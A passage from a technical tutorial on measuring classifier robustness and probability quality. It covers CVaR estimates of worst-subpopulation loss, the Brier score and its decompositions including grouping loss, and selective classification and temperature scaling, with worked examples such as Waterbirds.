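2. Divide the evaluation images, none of which the classifier has trained on, into two halves. On the first half, fit a regression that predicts the loss from Z. Any machine-learning method for regression can do this.
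3. Use the regression to predict the loss for each image in the second half, and calculate CVaR of these predictions.
4. Correct the result by comparing predicted with actual losses in the tail.
5. Exchange the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two results. The method also works with more than two parts.

If the second half has n images with actual losses ℓ_i and predicted losses m_i, the correction is

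(1/(αn)) · Σ (ℓ_i − m_i),

where the sum covers images whose predicted loss is above a threshold estimated on the first half.

Suppose the second half has 1,000 images and α is 20%. The 200 images with the highest predicted losses have an average predicted loss of 0.50 but an average actual loss of 0.42. The correction of −0.08 lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.42. The uncorrected estimate was too high because the highest predictions tend to include those that the regression overestimated.

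When the tail contains exactly a share α of the images, as here, the corrected estimate is the actual average loss of the images for which the regression predicted the highest losses. If the regression finds no pattern, however, it selects an arbitrary fifth of the images, and the estimate will be close to the average loss over all images. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the classifier is robust or that the regression is poor.

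Li and colleagues prove error bounds that depend on the accuracy of the regression and grow in proportion to 1/α. Under further conditions, the correction lets the error shrink as 1/√n even if the regression improves more slowly, and they derive a confidence interval for W_α. They also ran a simulation in which the rule for the correct label reversed for 5% of cases. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000 cases, the estimates at α = 30% approached the true value of 0.647.

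### The robustness certificate

Choosing α can be difficult. Li and colleagues suggest using the share of a known group as a guide. They wanted a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest such group made up 5% of the 4,788 warfarin patients in their data. At α = 5%, the worst-case loss of the four models they tested was up to six times the average loss.

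A researcher can instead fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which W_α does not exceed it. Li and colleagues call this share α* a certificate of robustness. The average loss is acceptable in every subpopulation that has a share of at least α* and differs only in the attributes Z, so a smaller α* is better.

Suppose the highest acceptable error rate in the ten-group example is 30%. The first classifier has an α* of 30% and the second an α* of 18.7%. If the limit were 10%, neither would have a certificate, because even the average error rate is 11.3%.

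W_α never rises as α grows, so bisection can find α*. Li and colleagues use the uncorrected CVaR for this search, so if the regression overestimates the losses in the tail, α* will be too high and the classifier will look less robust than it is.

### An experiment with satellite images

Li and colleagues tested whether W_α predicts which classifier will do best on future images. They used Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. The classifiers learned from 76,863 images taken up to 2013. The researchers estimated W_α on 11,483 other images from the same period and tested the classifiers on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

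They compared four classifiers. Three started from ImageNet weights: a DenseNet trained by ERM, a DenseNet trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM), and a DPN-68. IRM penalizes features whose relation to the label varies between environments. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, averages the weights of CLIP before and after further training on the task. The researchers chose a version about as accurate as the other classifiers on the earlier images. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent and mean cross-entropy.

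| Classifier | Earlier images | Later images | Later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61 / 2.78 | 56 / 2.84 | 38 / 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61 / 2.78 | 53 / 3.50 | 33 / 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59 / 2.44 | 51 / 2.94 | 31 / 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61 / 2.75 | 53 / 3.55 | 31 / 5.61 |

On the earlier images, the DenseNet with IRM does best by average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT does best by W_α when Z is all the recorded information about each image, and its lead grows as α falls. Results on the later images support choosing CLIP WiSE-FT. It was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the others overall and 5 to 7 points more accurate on images from Africa, where all four models did worst.

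Much of its advantage in cross-entropy probably comes from less confident errors. A classifier that gives all 62 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln 62, about 4.13. The other three classifiers have a higher loss on the African images, although they classify about a third of them correctly, so they must give the true class a very low probability on many of the images they get wrong. W_α with cross-entropy measures this overconfidence together with the accuracy on difficult subpopulations.

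The experiment is encouraging, but it covers only four classifiers and one dataset. CLIP models also had a reputation for robustness before the test, which is why it included one.

### The choice of attributes

The choice of Z determines which failures W_α can reveal. In the ten-group example, a coarse attribute could merge the groups into five pairs. The first classifier's error rates within the pairs would be 50 and 2%, 30 and 2%, 10 and 3%, 5 and 3%, and 4 and 4%, so the worst pair would have an average error rate of 26%. The table shows CVaR at 20% for this attribute and three other choices of Z.

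| Attributes Z | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| The pair | 26.0% |
| The group | 40.0% |
| The image and its label | 56.5% |

Adding attributes cannot lower the true W_α, because every subpopulation that can be formed with the coarser attributes can also be formed with the finer ones. If Z contains both the image and its label, the expected loss is the loss on that image. W_α is then the CVaR over single images, and with zero-one loss it is again the error rate divided by α, capped at 1.

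For spurious correlations, it matters whether Z includes the label. If Z is only the background, the invented Waterbirds classifier has test error rates of 9.6% on land and 12.8% on water, so W_α at 11% is 12.8%. Each background contains many landbirds, which hide the failure on waterbirds over land. Adding the label to Z raises W_α to 40%. In the satellite experiment, adding the label also considerably raised the worst-case loss of every classifier.

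Including both the image and the label in Z has a disadvantage when some labels are wrong. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of images at random and a classifier always recognizes the object. If Z is the image alone, the expected zero-one loss is 5% for every image, and so W_α is also 5%. If Z also includes the label, the loss is 100% on every mislabelled image, and W_α is 100% at α = 5%.

Richer attributes also make the regression harder to fit. Li and colleagues allow Z to include images or text, and suggest using deep networks for the regression then. They replace the class label with CLIP's encoding of a short description of the class, so that the regression can use similarities between classes. All these options require data on the relevant attribute. When the attribute is unknown, *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) recommends controlling the tail of the losses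 over all individuals, which can make performance more even without identifying any group.

### One pooled tail or a tail for each image

The order of averaging also matters when the same image could have different labels. For example, two patients may have identical-looking X-rays when only one of them is ill. Löhr and colleagues distinguish the CVaR over all cases, which pools images and labels, from a CVaR calculated for each image over its possible labels and then averaged over the images.

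Suppose one classifier is always wrong on 10% of images and always right on the rest. Another has a 10% chance of being wrong on every image, because the label is uncertain. Both have an average zero-one loss of 0.1. At α = 10%, the order of the calculation gives these results:

| Calculation | Always wrong on 10% of images | 10% risk on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over all cases | 1 | 1 |
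| Average of the per-image CVaRs | 0.1 | 1 |
| CVaR of the per-image expected losses | 1 | 0.1 |

The average of per-image CVaRs is a poor measure of failures on minority groups. The first classifier could be failing on an entire group, but its perfect results elsewhere would offset the failure in the average. Löhr and colleagues give a medical example in which small errors on most patients conceal large errors on a few. Calculating this average also requires the true label probabilities for each image, which are rarely known.

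They choose the pooled version for safety-critical applications, where large errors should be rare whatever their source.

A researcher can also calculate CVaR within each group. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) does this for nursery-school applications, grouping families by financial situation. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) generalizes this to allow statistics other than the mean to summarize each group's losses. Among blond men, for example, CVaR could reveal high losses on those with glasses that the group's average might hide. The loss must be graded, because with zero-one loss a group's CVaR depends only on its error rate.

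## The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average over all test images of squared errors like those in the previous sections. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 in the *Monthly Weather Review* to check forecasts such as "a 70% chance of rain". One day's weather cannot prove such a forecast right or wrong, so the score compares many forecasts with their outcomes. Similarly, one image's label cannot prove a classifier's probability right or wrong.

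### The two-class and many-class formulas

With two classes, let p_i be the probability that a classifier gives to one chosen class, such as "waterbird". Let y_i be 1 if image i belongs to that class and 0 if it does not. Over n images, the Brier score is

BS = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)².

The choice of class makes no difference, because each image contributes (1 − probability of its true class)² either way. The score lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

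Brier's original formula works for any number of classes. It adds up the squared differences for all of them:

BS = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²,

where p_ik is the probability of class k for image i, and y_ik is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes, this is exactly twice the two-class score, so it runs from 0 to 2. A waterbird that receives a probability of 0.2 for "waterbird" adds 0.64 under the first formula and 1.28 under the second. Both conventions are in use, so a reader should check which one a paper follows before comparing scores. The examples below use the two-class formula.

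With three or more classes, the loss (1 − probability of the true class)² is no longer a substitute for Brier's formula, because it rewards distorted probabilities. Suppose an image has true class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected loss under Brier's formula is lowest when the classifier outputs exactly these values, but under the shorter formula it is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032.

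### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the lowest expected score. For two classes, the proof takes one line. Let q be the true probability that an image shows a waterbird, and p the predicted one. The loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

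Only the first term depends on the prediction. It is zero if p = q and positive otherwise.

The blurred bird from the discussion of hedging has an 80% chance of being a waterbird. The honest prediction of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.160, compared with 0.1825 for a prediction of 0.65, which minimized the tail loss at one threshold, and 0.200 for a prediction of 1. Absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper, because its expected value for this bird is 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at the exaggerated prediction of p = 1.

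The extra loss (p − q)² depends only on the size of the error, not on its direction. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) discusses a case where this conflicts with intuition. If an event has a 10% chance, a prediction of 0% has an expected loss of 0.1000 and a prediction of 25% has 0.1125. The model that rules the event out therefore gets the better expected Brier score, although many people would prefer the one that gives some warning.

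### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.20 could come from badly chosen probabilities or from a classifier that cannot tell the classes apart. Allan Murphy published a decomposition in 1973 that separates these two problems. Sort the images into sets with the same prediction. Let f_j be the prediction for set j, w_j the set's share of all images, o_j the observed frequency of the chosen class within the set, and o its frequency among all images. Then

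BS = Σ_j w_j (f_j − o_j)² − Σ_j w_j (o_j − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is reliability, also known as calibration loss. Despite the name, high reliability is bad, because it means predictions differ from observed frequencies. The second term is resolution, which is high if the classifier separates images into sets with very different class frequencies. The last is uncertainty, which depends only on the mix of classes.

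Suppose a classifier sorts 100 images, half of them waterbirds, into two sets:

| Predicted probability of "waterbird" | Images | Waterbirds among them | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 32 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 18 | 0.3 |

Reliability is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, and uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.20, the same as the average of the 100 squared errors. Replacing the two predictions with 0.8 and 0.3, a correction called recalibration, would reduce the reliability term to 0 and the score to 0.19. Recalibration would not change any predicted labels here, so accuracy would stay at 74%.

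Uncertainty is also the score of a classifier that ignores the image and always predicts the overall class frequency. This baseline is 0.25 with balanced classes, but only 0.115 on the CelebA test set, where 13.3% of the people are blond. A score of 0.11 would therefore be much better than the baseline on balanced data but barely better on CelebA. The Brier skill score, 1 − BS / [o(1 − o)], measures this improvement, which is 56% on balanced data and 5% on CelebA.

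### Grouping loss

Murphy's terms do not distinguish between images with the same prediction, even if their true probabilities differ. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The prediction is calibrated, but the set could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

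Meelis Kull and Peter Flach introduced the term grouping loss for the cost of such differences. To derive it, let S be the prediction for an image and Q its true probability given everything visible in the image. By the identity above, the expected loss on the image is (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q). Now let C be the average of Q over all images with the same prediction. Within such a set, the differences between Q and C average to zero, so the average of (S − Q)² is (S − C)² plus the variance of Q. Averaging over all images gives

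BS = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which remains even if every prediction equals the true probability. In the cancer example, the two subgroups must be of equal size for the average to be 60%. The calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible loss is half of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08, which gives a total of 0.24.

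Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, proves the two-class version and describes grouping loss as an information gap between what the features reveal and what the classifier uses. Tasche also notes that Murphy and Winkler observed in 1977 that a forecast can match the observed frequencies and still be far from the true probabilities. Terminology varies, and Tasche uses "calibration loss" for the first two terms together, so a calibration loss of zero is a much stronger condition in that paper.

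Grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to Murphy's uncertainty minus resolution. Labels and predictions are enough to calculate this sum, but separating the two losses also requires Q, the true probability for each image, which can't be determined from a single label.

### A classifier that uses only the background

Suppose half of the test images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear against the matching background. Suppose also that a classifier ignores the bird and gives a probability of 0.95 to "waterbird" if the background is water and 0.95 to "landbird" if it is land.

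| Background | Share of images | Probability given to the true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the bird | 95% | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Misleading | 5% | 0.05 | 0.9025 |

The Brier score is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475. This classifier looks excellent in Murphy's decomposition. Its reliability term is 0, because exactly 95% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence are correct. Its resolution is 0.45² = 0.2025 out of a possible 0.25, which gives a skill score of 81%.

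In the other decomposition, the whole score of 0.0475 is grouping loss if the bird is always clearly visible. The image then determines the label, so Q is either 0 or 1 and the irreducible loss is 0. The calibration loss is also 0. The grouping loss arises because the classifier gives the same prediction to all images with water backgrounds, although Q is 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds. The variance of Q among these images is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

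Suppose a second classifier always recognizes the bird and ignores the background, but annotators gave 5% of the images the wrong label at random. The classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the class it recognizes, which matches the rate of correct labels. Its loss is 0.0025 on 95% of the images and 0.9025 on the rest, so it has the same Brier score as the first classifier, 0.0475, with the same reliability and resolution. But its grouping loss is 0, and the whole score is irreducible. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut even if it has good overall calibration, high accuracy and a low Brier score.

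Recalibration cannot help the first classifier. It can change 0.95 to another number, but all images with a water background would still receive the same number. Tasche reports that Kull and Flach advise training a new model if the grouping loss is too high.

### When the correlation weakens

If a share m of the test images have a matching background, the background-only classifier has a Brier score of 0.9025 − 0.9m. Its calibration loss is (0.95 − m)² and its grouping loss is m(1 − m).

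| Matching backgrounds | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.0925 | 0.0025 | 0.0900 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.1600 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4525 | 0.2025 | 0.2500 |

At a match rate of 50%, the background carries no information about the bird. Accuracy falls to 50%, and the Brier score rises to 0.4525, far above the 0.25 of a classifier that always predicts 0.5. The classifier still assigns 95% probability to every answer it gives, so it is now badly calibrated as well. Always predicting 0.5 would give a better Brier score at any match rate below 72.5%.

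Calibration loss grows slowly at first. When the match rate falls from 95% to 90%, accuracy drops by five points and the Brier score almost doubles, but calibration loss accounts for only 0.0025 of the new score. Someone who monitored only this term could miss the early stages of the failure.

### Estimating the grouping loss

Although nobody observes Q, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They apply it to the event that the predicted class is correct:

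1. Sort the test images into bins by the confidence of the prediction.
2. Within each bin, use part of the images to fit a decision tree that divides them into regions with different accuracy. The tree works on the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer.
3. On the remaining images, measure the accuracy in each region. The variance between regions is the part of the grouping loss that the tree has found.
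4. Subtract two corrections, one for sampling error and one for the differences in confidence within a bin.

If a bin has an average accuracy of 70% and the tree splits it into equal halves with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the estimated grouping loss in that bin is 0.01 before the corrections. The correction for sampling error matters when regions are small. With 30 images per region and a true accuracy of 70% everywhere, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.007 between regions.

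Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, most had substantial grouping loss, which recalibration did not reduce. ConvNeXt Tiny, for example, was calibrated on average after recalibration but strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. The researchers found similar results on artificially corrupted images, but little or no grouping loss on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. They suggest that grouping loss is larger when test images differ from the training data.

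The low values on ordinary images are weaker evidence than the high values on ImageNet-R, because the method gives only a lower bound. For the background-only classifier, a tree that separated matching from misleading backgrounds would give the full grouping loss of 0.0475, but it could separate them only if the network's second-to-last layer still contained information about the bird. Without that information, the estimate would be close to zero even though the classifier relies entirely on the background.

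### Comparison with log loss and calibration error

Log loss (cross-entropy) is also strictly proper and decomposes into the same three parts, with different formulas. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It is the average absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of images. The table shows all three measures for balanced classes.

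| Classifier | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background-only, 95% matching | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.199 | 0 |
| The same, but with 0.99 instead of 0.95 | 95% | 0.0491 | 0.240 | 0.04 |
| Background-only, 50% matching | 50% | 0.4525 | 1.524 | 0.45 |
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 0 |

Raising the confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the Brier score by 3% and log loss by 21%, since log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. Neither score reveals the shortcut in the first row, because a classifier that recognizes every bird would have the same scores if 5% of the test labels were wrong.

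ECE is zero for both the first and the last classifier, although the last has learned nothing. ECE can also miss miscalibration. Suppose a classifier states a confidence of 0.6 for half of its predictions and 0.8 for the other half, and is right on 70% of each half. If both values fall in the same bin, the average confidence is 0.7 and ECE is 0. With separate bins, ECE is 0.1. Wide bins can therefore lower ECE, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that they inflate estimates of grouping loss, because they mix images with different predictions.

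Researchers often report ECE alongside AUC, the probability that a random positive case receives a higher score than a random negative one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that there is no principled way to combine them when one model has the better AUC and the other the better ECE. The parts of the Brier score or of log loss have the same unit, so they can be added. In breast cancer data, for example, a model built from decision trees had a lower AUC than a logistic regression (0.574 against 0.601) but a better log loss (0.155 against 0.156) because it was better calibrated. The difference in log loss is small, and the two models' Brier scores were the same to four decimal places.

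### The Brier score as an average decision cost

The Brier score can also be read as the average loss from decisions based on a classifier's probabilities. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of c and a missed case has a loss of 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. Someone who trusts the predictions should act whenever the predicted probability p is at least c. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.05, and a 5% risk is enough to act on.

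Now suppose that c is unknown and every value is equally likely. A positive case with prediction p is missed whenever c is above p, and the average cost is

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2.

A negative case causes a false alarm whenever c is at most p, and its average cost is

∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p² / 2.

Both are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average cost. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) scales the two costs to sum to 2 on average, which makes the average cost equal to the Brier score. Flores and colleagues state the same equality for costs that sum to 1, but their proof contains the factor of two. The difference does not affect how the score ranks classifiers.

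For the background-only classifier with 95% matching backgrounds, decisions follow the background for any c between 0.05 and 0.95. The 5% of images with misleading backgrounds then split evenly into misses and false alarms, giving an average loss of 0.025. Outside this range, the user assigns every image to the same class, and the average loss is lower. Averaged over all values of c, the loss is 0.02375, half the Brier score of 0.0475. Accuracy corresponds to c = 0.5, where both errors are equally bad.

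This interpretation depends on how the user sets the threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models on the same data. Model A is a naive Bayes classifier and model B is a decision tree. Model A ranks cases better, with an AUC of 0.791 against 0.671 for model B. The table shows their average cost when all values of c are equally likely.

| How the user sets the threshold | Model A | Model B |
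|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c (Brier score) | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of positive predictions equals c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

B is better for a user who relies on the probability values themselves, and the Brier score is a suitable measure for that user. The score can mislead a user who only ranks the cases by probability, for whom A is better because its poor calibration doesn't matter for ranking.

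Log loss gives each c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so c = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as c = 0.5. It suits applications where one type of error is far worse than the other.

Melissa Assel and colleagues criticized the Brier score in 2017 because it includes values of c that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with a version restricted to a plausible range from a to b. They move each prediction and label outside this range to the nearer end, subtract the Brier score of the adjusted labels from that of the adjusted predictions, and divide by b − a. For example, guidelines for preventive breast cancer treatment recommend the drug tamoxifen above a risk threshold of between 1.66% and 3%. Of the four models they tested, one had the worst full Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score within this range, 0.000545 against 0.000662. The restricted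 score is proper but not strictly so, because for a given label it gives equal scores to all predictions below a.

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score are still uncommon. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the evaluation methods in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, over half of the papers on two-class problems reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule.

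### Common misreadings

Hoessly uses simulations with known true probabilities to correct five misreadings of the Brier score. Some of the simulations use risks of osteoporosis and smoking estimated from a US health survey. Two patients with the same records can have different outcomes, so the irreducible loss is usually much larger in clinical data than in clear photographs.

Even a model that predicts the true probabilities can have a Brier score above 0, so it is a mistake to expect a perfect model to score 0. When the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, predicting them exactly gave a median score of 0.167. A score of 0 requires every prediction to be exactly 0 or 1 and correct, which in medicine suggests an error in the data or the analysis. A score near 0 is plausible for photographs with an obvious subject and reliable labels. But if 5% of the labels are wrong at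 random, even the best possible classifier has an expected score of 0.0475.

A lower Brier score also does not mean that a model is better if the scores come from different datasets. A model that overstated every osteoporosis risk by 0.1 had a median score of 0.064, while predictions of smoking that matched the true probabilities had 0.168. This can happen even when the class frequencies are the same. In two simulations where half of all outcomes were positive, perfect predictions scored 0.200 when the true probabilities clustered around 0.5, and predictions with random errors scored 0.179 when the true probabilities were spread evenly.

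Comparisons of Brier scores are more meaningful on the same test set, but the scores still vary by chance. With 300 cases and evenly spread probabilities, 95% of the scores for perfectly calibrated predictions fell between 0.144 and 0.190. For the background-only classifier with 95% matching backgrounds, the standard error of the Brier score is about 0.011 with 300 images and 0.0026 with 5,794, the size of the Waterbirds test set.

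A low score does not prove good calibration either. The biased osteoporosis model scored only 0.01 worse than perfect predictions, even though it predicted an average risk of 17% and only about 7% of the people had the disease. Its score of 0.064 looks low mainly because the disease is rare. Predicting 7% for everyone would score about 0.065.

The last two misreadings concern the reference value o(1 − o). A score close to it does not prove that a model is useless, because the true probabilities may all be close to the overall frequency. Perfect predictions of smoking beat the reference by a median of only 0.026. Reasonable predictions can also score above the reference. With 300 cases and true probabilities between 0 and 0.2, perfect predictions exceeded it in 6% of the simulations. But chance cannot explain a large excess on a large test set. If the background-only classifier scored 0.4525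 on thousands of images, against a reference of 0.25, its probabilities would have to be wrong.

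## Comparing classifiers that have the same accuracy

Suppose a test set of 100 bird photographs contains 95 majority images, whose background matches the bird, and 5 minority images, whose background does not. Four hypothetical classifiers each get 95 images right, but they differ in which images they misclassify and in how confident their predictions are.

| Classifier | Probability given to the true class |
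|---|---|
| A | 0.95 on majority images, 0.05 on minority images |
| B | 0.95 on majority images, 0.45 on minority images |
| C | 0.95 on 90 majority images and all minority images, 0.05 on the other 5 majority images |
| D | 0.815 on majority images, 0.45 on minority images |

With the majority and minority images as the two groups, the measures are:

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
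| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% | 94.7% | 0% |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0175 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| CVaR of the squared error at 5% | 0.9025 | 0.3025 | 0.9025 | 0.3025 |

Classifier A behaves like the background-only classifier from the previous section, so it has the same Brier score. Its worst 5% of cases are its five errors, each with a squared error of 0.9025, so its CVaR is also 0.9025. D's probability on the majority images is 0.8154 before rounding, so its Brier score equals that of A and C.

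### What separates each pair

A and C have the same list of losses, with 95 values of 0.0025 and five of 0.9025. Any measure that uses only this list gives both classifiers the same value, whatever the loss function or the size of the tail. Worst-group accuracy gives them different values because it also uses the group labels. A misclassifies every minority image, while C misclassifies none of them and about 5% of the majority images.

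A and D have the same worst-group accuracy and the same Brier score, but A's CVaR is three times D's. Five confident errors account for 95% of A's Brier score, while D's five errors account for 32% of its score. The rest of D's score comes from uncertainty in its correct predictions.

B and D differ only in their Brier scores. They make the same hesitant errors on the minority images, but B is more confident on the majority images, where it is right. CVaR at 5% misses this difference because the tail contains only the five errors. A larger tail would include some of the majority images:

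| α | A and C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.3025 | 0.3025 |
| 10% | 0.4525 | 0.1525 | 0.1683 |
| 20% | 0.2275 | 0.0775 | 0.1012 |
| 50% | 0.0925 | 0.0325 | 0.0609 |
| 100% | 0.0475 | 0.0175 | 0.0475 |

CVaR at α = 100% is the Brier score, so D, which has the same CVaR as B at small α, has the same value as A there. Reporting the Brier score together with CVaR at a small α therefore separates A, B and D without group labels, but CVaR doesn't separate A from C at any α.

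### Confident errors in minority groups

The difference between high-confidence and low-confidence errors matters when a person can check some of the predictions. A reviewer who checks every prediction with a confidence below 0.6 would find all five errors made by B or D without checking any correct predictions. A and C have a confidence of 0.95 on every image, so no threshold separates their errors from their correct predictions.

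A selective classifier uses this idea by giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether this helps minority groups. They trained networks by ERM on CelebA, Waterbirds, two text datasets and CheXpert-device, a set of chest X-rays in which the task is to detect fluid around the lung. The spurious attribute in CheXpert-device is a support device, such as a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. Patients with fluid but no device are a clinically important minority group, because doctors may not have diagnosed them yet.

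As the threshold rose, average accuracy on the remaining predictions improved on all five datasets. Accuracy on the worst group did not follow:

- On CelebA it fell. The more confident the network was about an image in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, a set of online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered half of the cases. Accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

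A second estimate of confidence, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, gave similar results. The worst groups contained a disproportionate number of confident errors, so networks trained by ERM seem to resemble A more than B on these images.

Jones and colleagues explain the decline on CelebA in terms of the margin, which equals a prediction's confidence if the prediction is correct and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, they define confidence as ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted class. They prove that for many symmetric margin distributions, including the normal distribution, raising the confidence threshold increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below 50%.

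Suppose a group's margins are normally distributed with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, so that accuracy is 40% without a threshold. If the classifier answers only when p is at least 0.88, which is a confidence of 1, accuracy falls to 32%, because a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions pass the threshold. With a mean of +0.25, the same threshold would raise accuracy from 60% to 68%. The result explains CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was below 50% without a threshold. It does not explain the mixed results on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where worst-group accuracy was above 50% without a threshold and the margins were not symmetric.

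Even when abstaining improves accuracy on the worst group, the gain can be smaller than it should be. Jones and colleagues compare each classifier with a reference that keeps the same total numbers of correct and wrong predictions, chosen without regard to group. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 100 images in the worst group right and 855 of 900 others. After it abstains on half of all images, 480 correct predictions and 20 errors remain, and average accuracy rises from 91.5% to 96%. The reference would keep 480/915 of the worst group's correct predictions and 20/85 of its errors, raising accuracy on that group from 60% to 77%. If the classifier actually keeps 25 correct predictions and 15 errors in that group, its accuracy there rises to only 62.5%. In the experiment, the networks' accuracy on the worst group was well below the reference's.

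Group DRO largely removed the problem. Before any abstention, its networks had similar accuracy and similar margin distributions across groups. As the threshold rose, worst-group accuracy increased at about the same rate as the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. One plausible reason is that Group DRO minimizes the worst group's cross-entropy rather than its error rate, and cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily.

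### Flattening the probabilities

A classifier can lower its CVaR without learning anything new about the minority images. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's class scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this divides the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by T. Values above 1 move every probability towards 0.5, and no predicted label changes. Researchers usually choose T to minimize the log loss on validation images, but nothing prevents them from choosing a larger value. The effect on A would be:

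| T | True class, majority | True class, minority | Brier score | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 0.187 | 0.0662 | 0.6616 |
| 5 | 0.643 | 0.357 | 0.1417 | 0.4136 |
| 20 | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.2183 | 0.2881 |
| Limit for large T | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

For any finite T, A still has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Its CVaR falls by almost three quarters, which could be mistaken for a gain in robustness, but its Brier score rises to more than five times its original value. A fall in CVaR is therefore convincing evidence of greater robustness only if the Brier score does not rise.

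D passes this test. Flattening A's probabilities until its CVaR matches D's 0.3025 requires a T of about 14.7, which raises A's Brier score to 0.2075, more than four times D's. D is less confident on minority images than on majority images, so its confidence helps indicate where it fails. A is equally confident on both groups, and a single temperature cannot create a difference between them.

Selective classification, in which a classifier labels only the images it is most confident about, offers another check because flattening does not change the order of the images by confidence. If a two-class classifier labels only half of the images, flattening changes neither which half it labels nor its accuracy in each group. Jones and colleagues prove this for any transformation that preserves the order of the confidences and treats both classes symmetrically.

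Moderate scaling can also be a genuine improvement. Suppose a classifier makes the same errors as A but with a confidence of 0.999 on every image. Its Brier score is 0.0499 and its CVaR is 0.998. Using temperature scaling to reduce its confidence to 0.95 lowers these to A's values of 0.0475 and 0.9025, but the classifier still misclassifies the same images. To keep such effects out of a comparison between two training methods, a researcher can first apply temperature scaling to both classifiers, choosing T by the same rule on the same validation images.

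This correction will not remove A's confident errors. On validation images with the same mix of groups, A has an accuracy of 95% and a confidence of 0.95, so the best T is 1.

### The Brier score of the worst group

With group labels, the Brier score can also measure how badly a classifier does on its worst group. For two classes, let p_i be the probability given to the true class of image i, and let group g contain n_g images. Then

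BS_g = (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} (1 − p_i)²,

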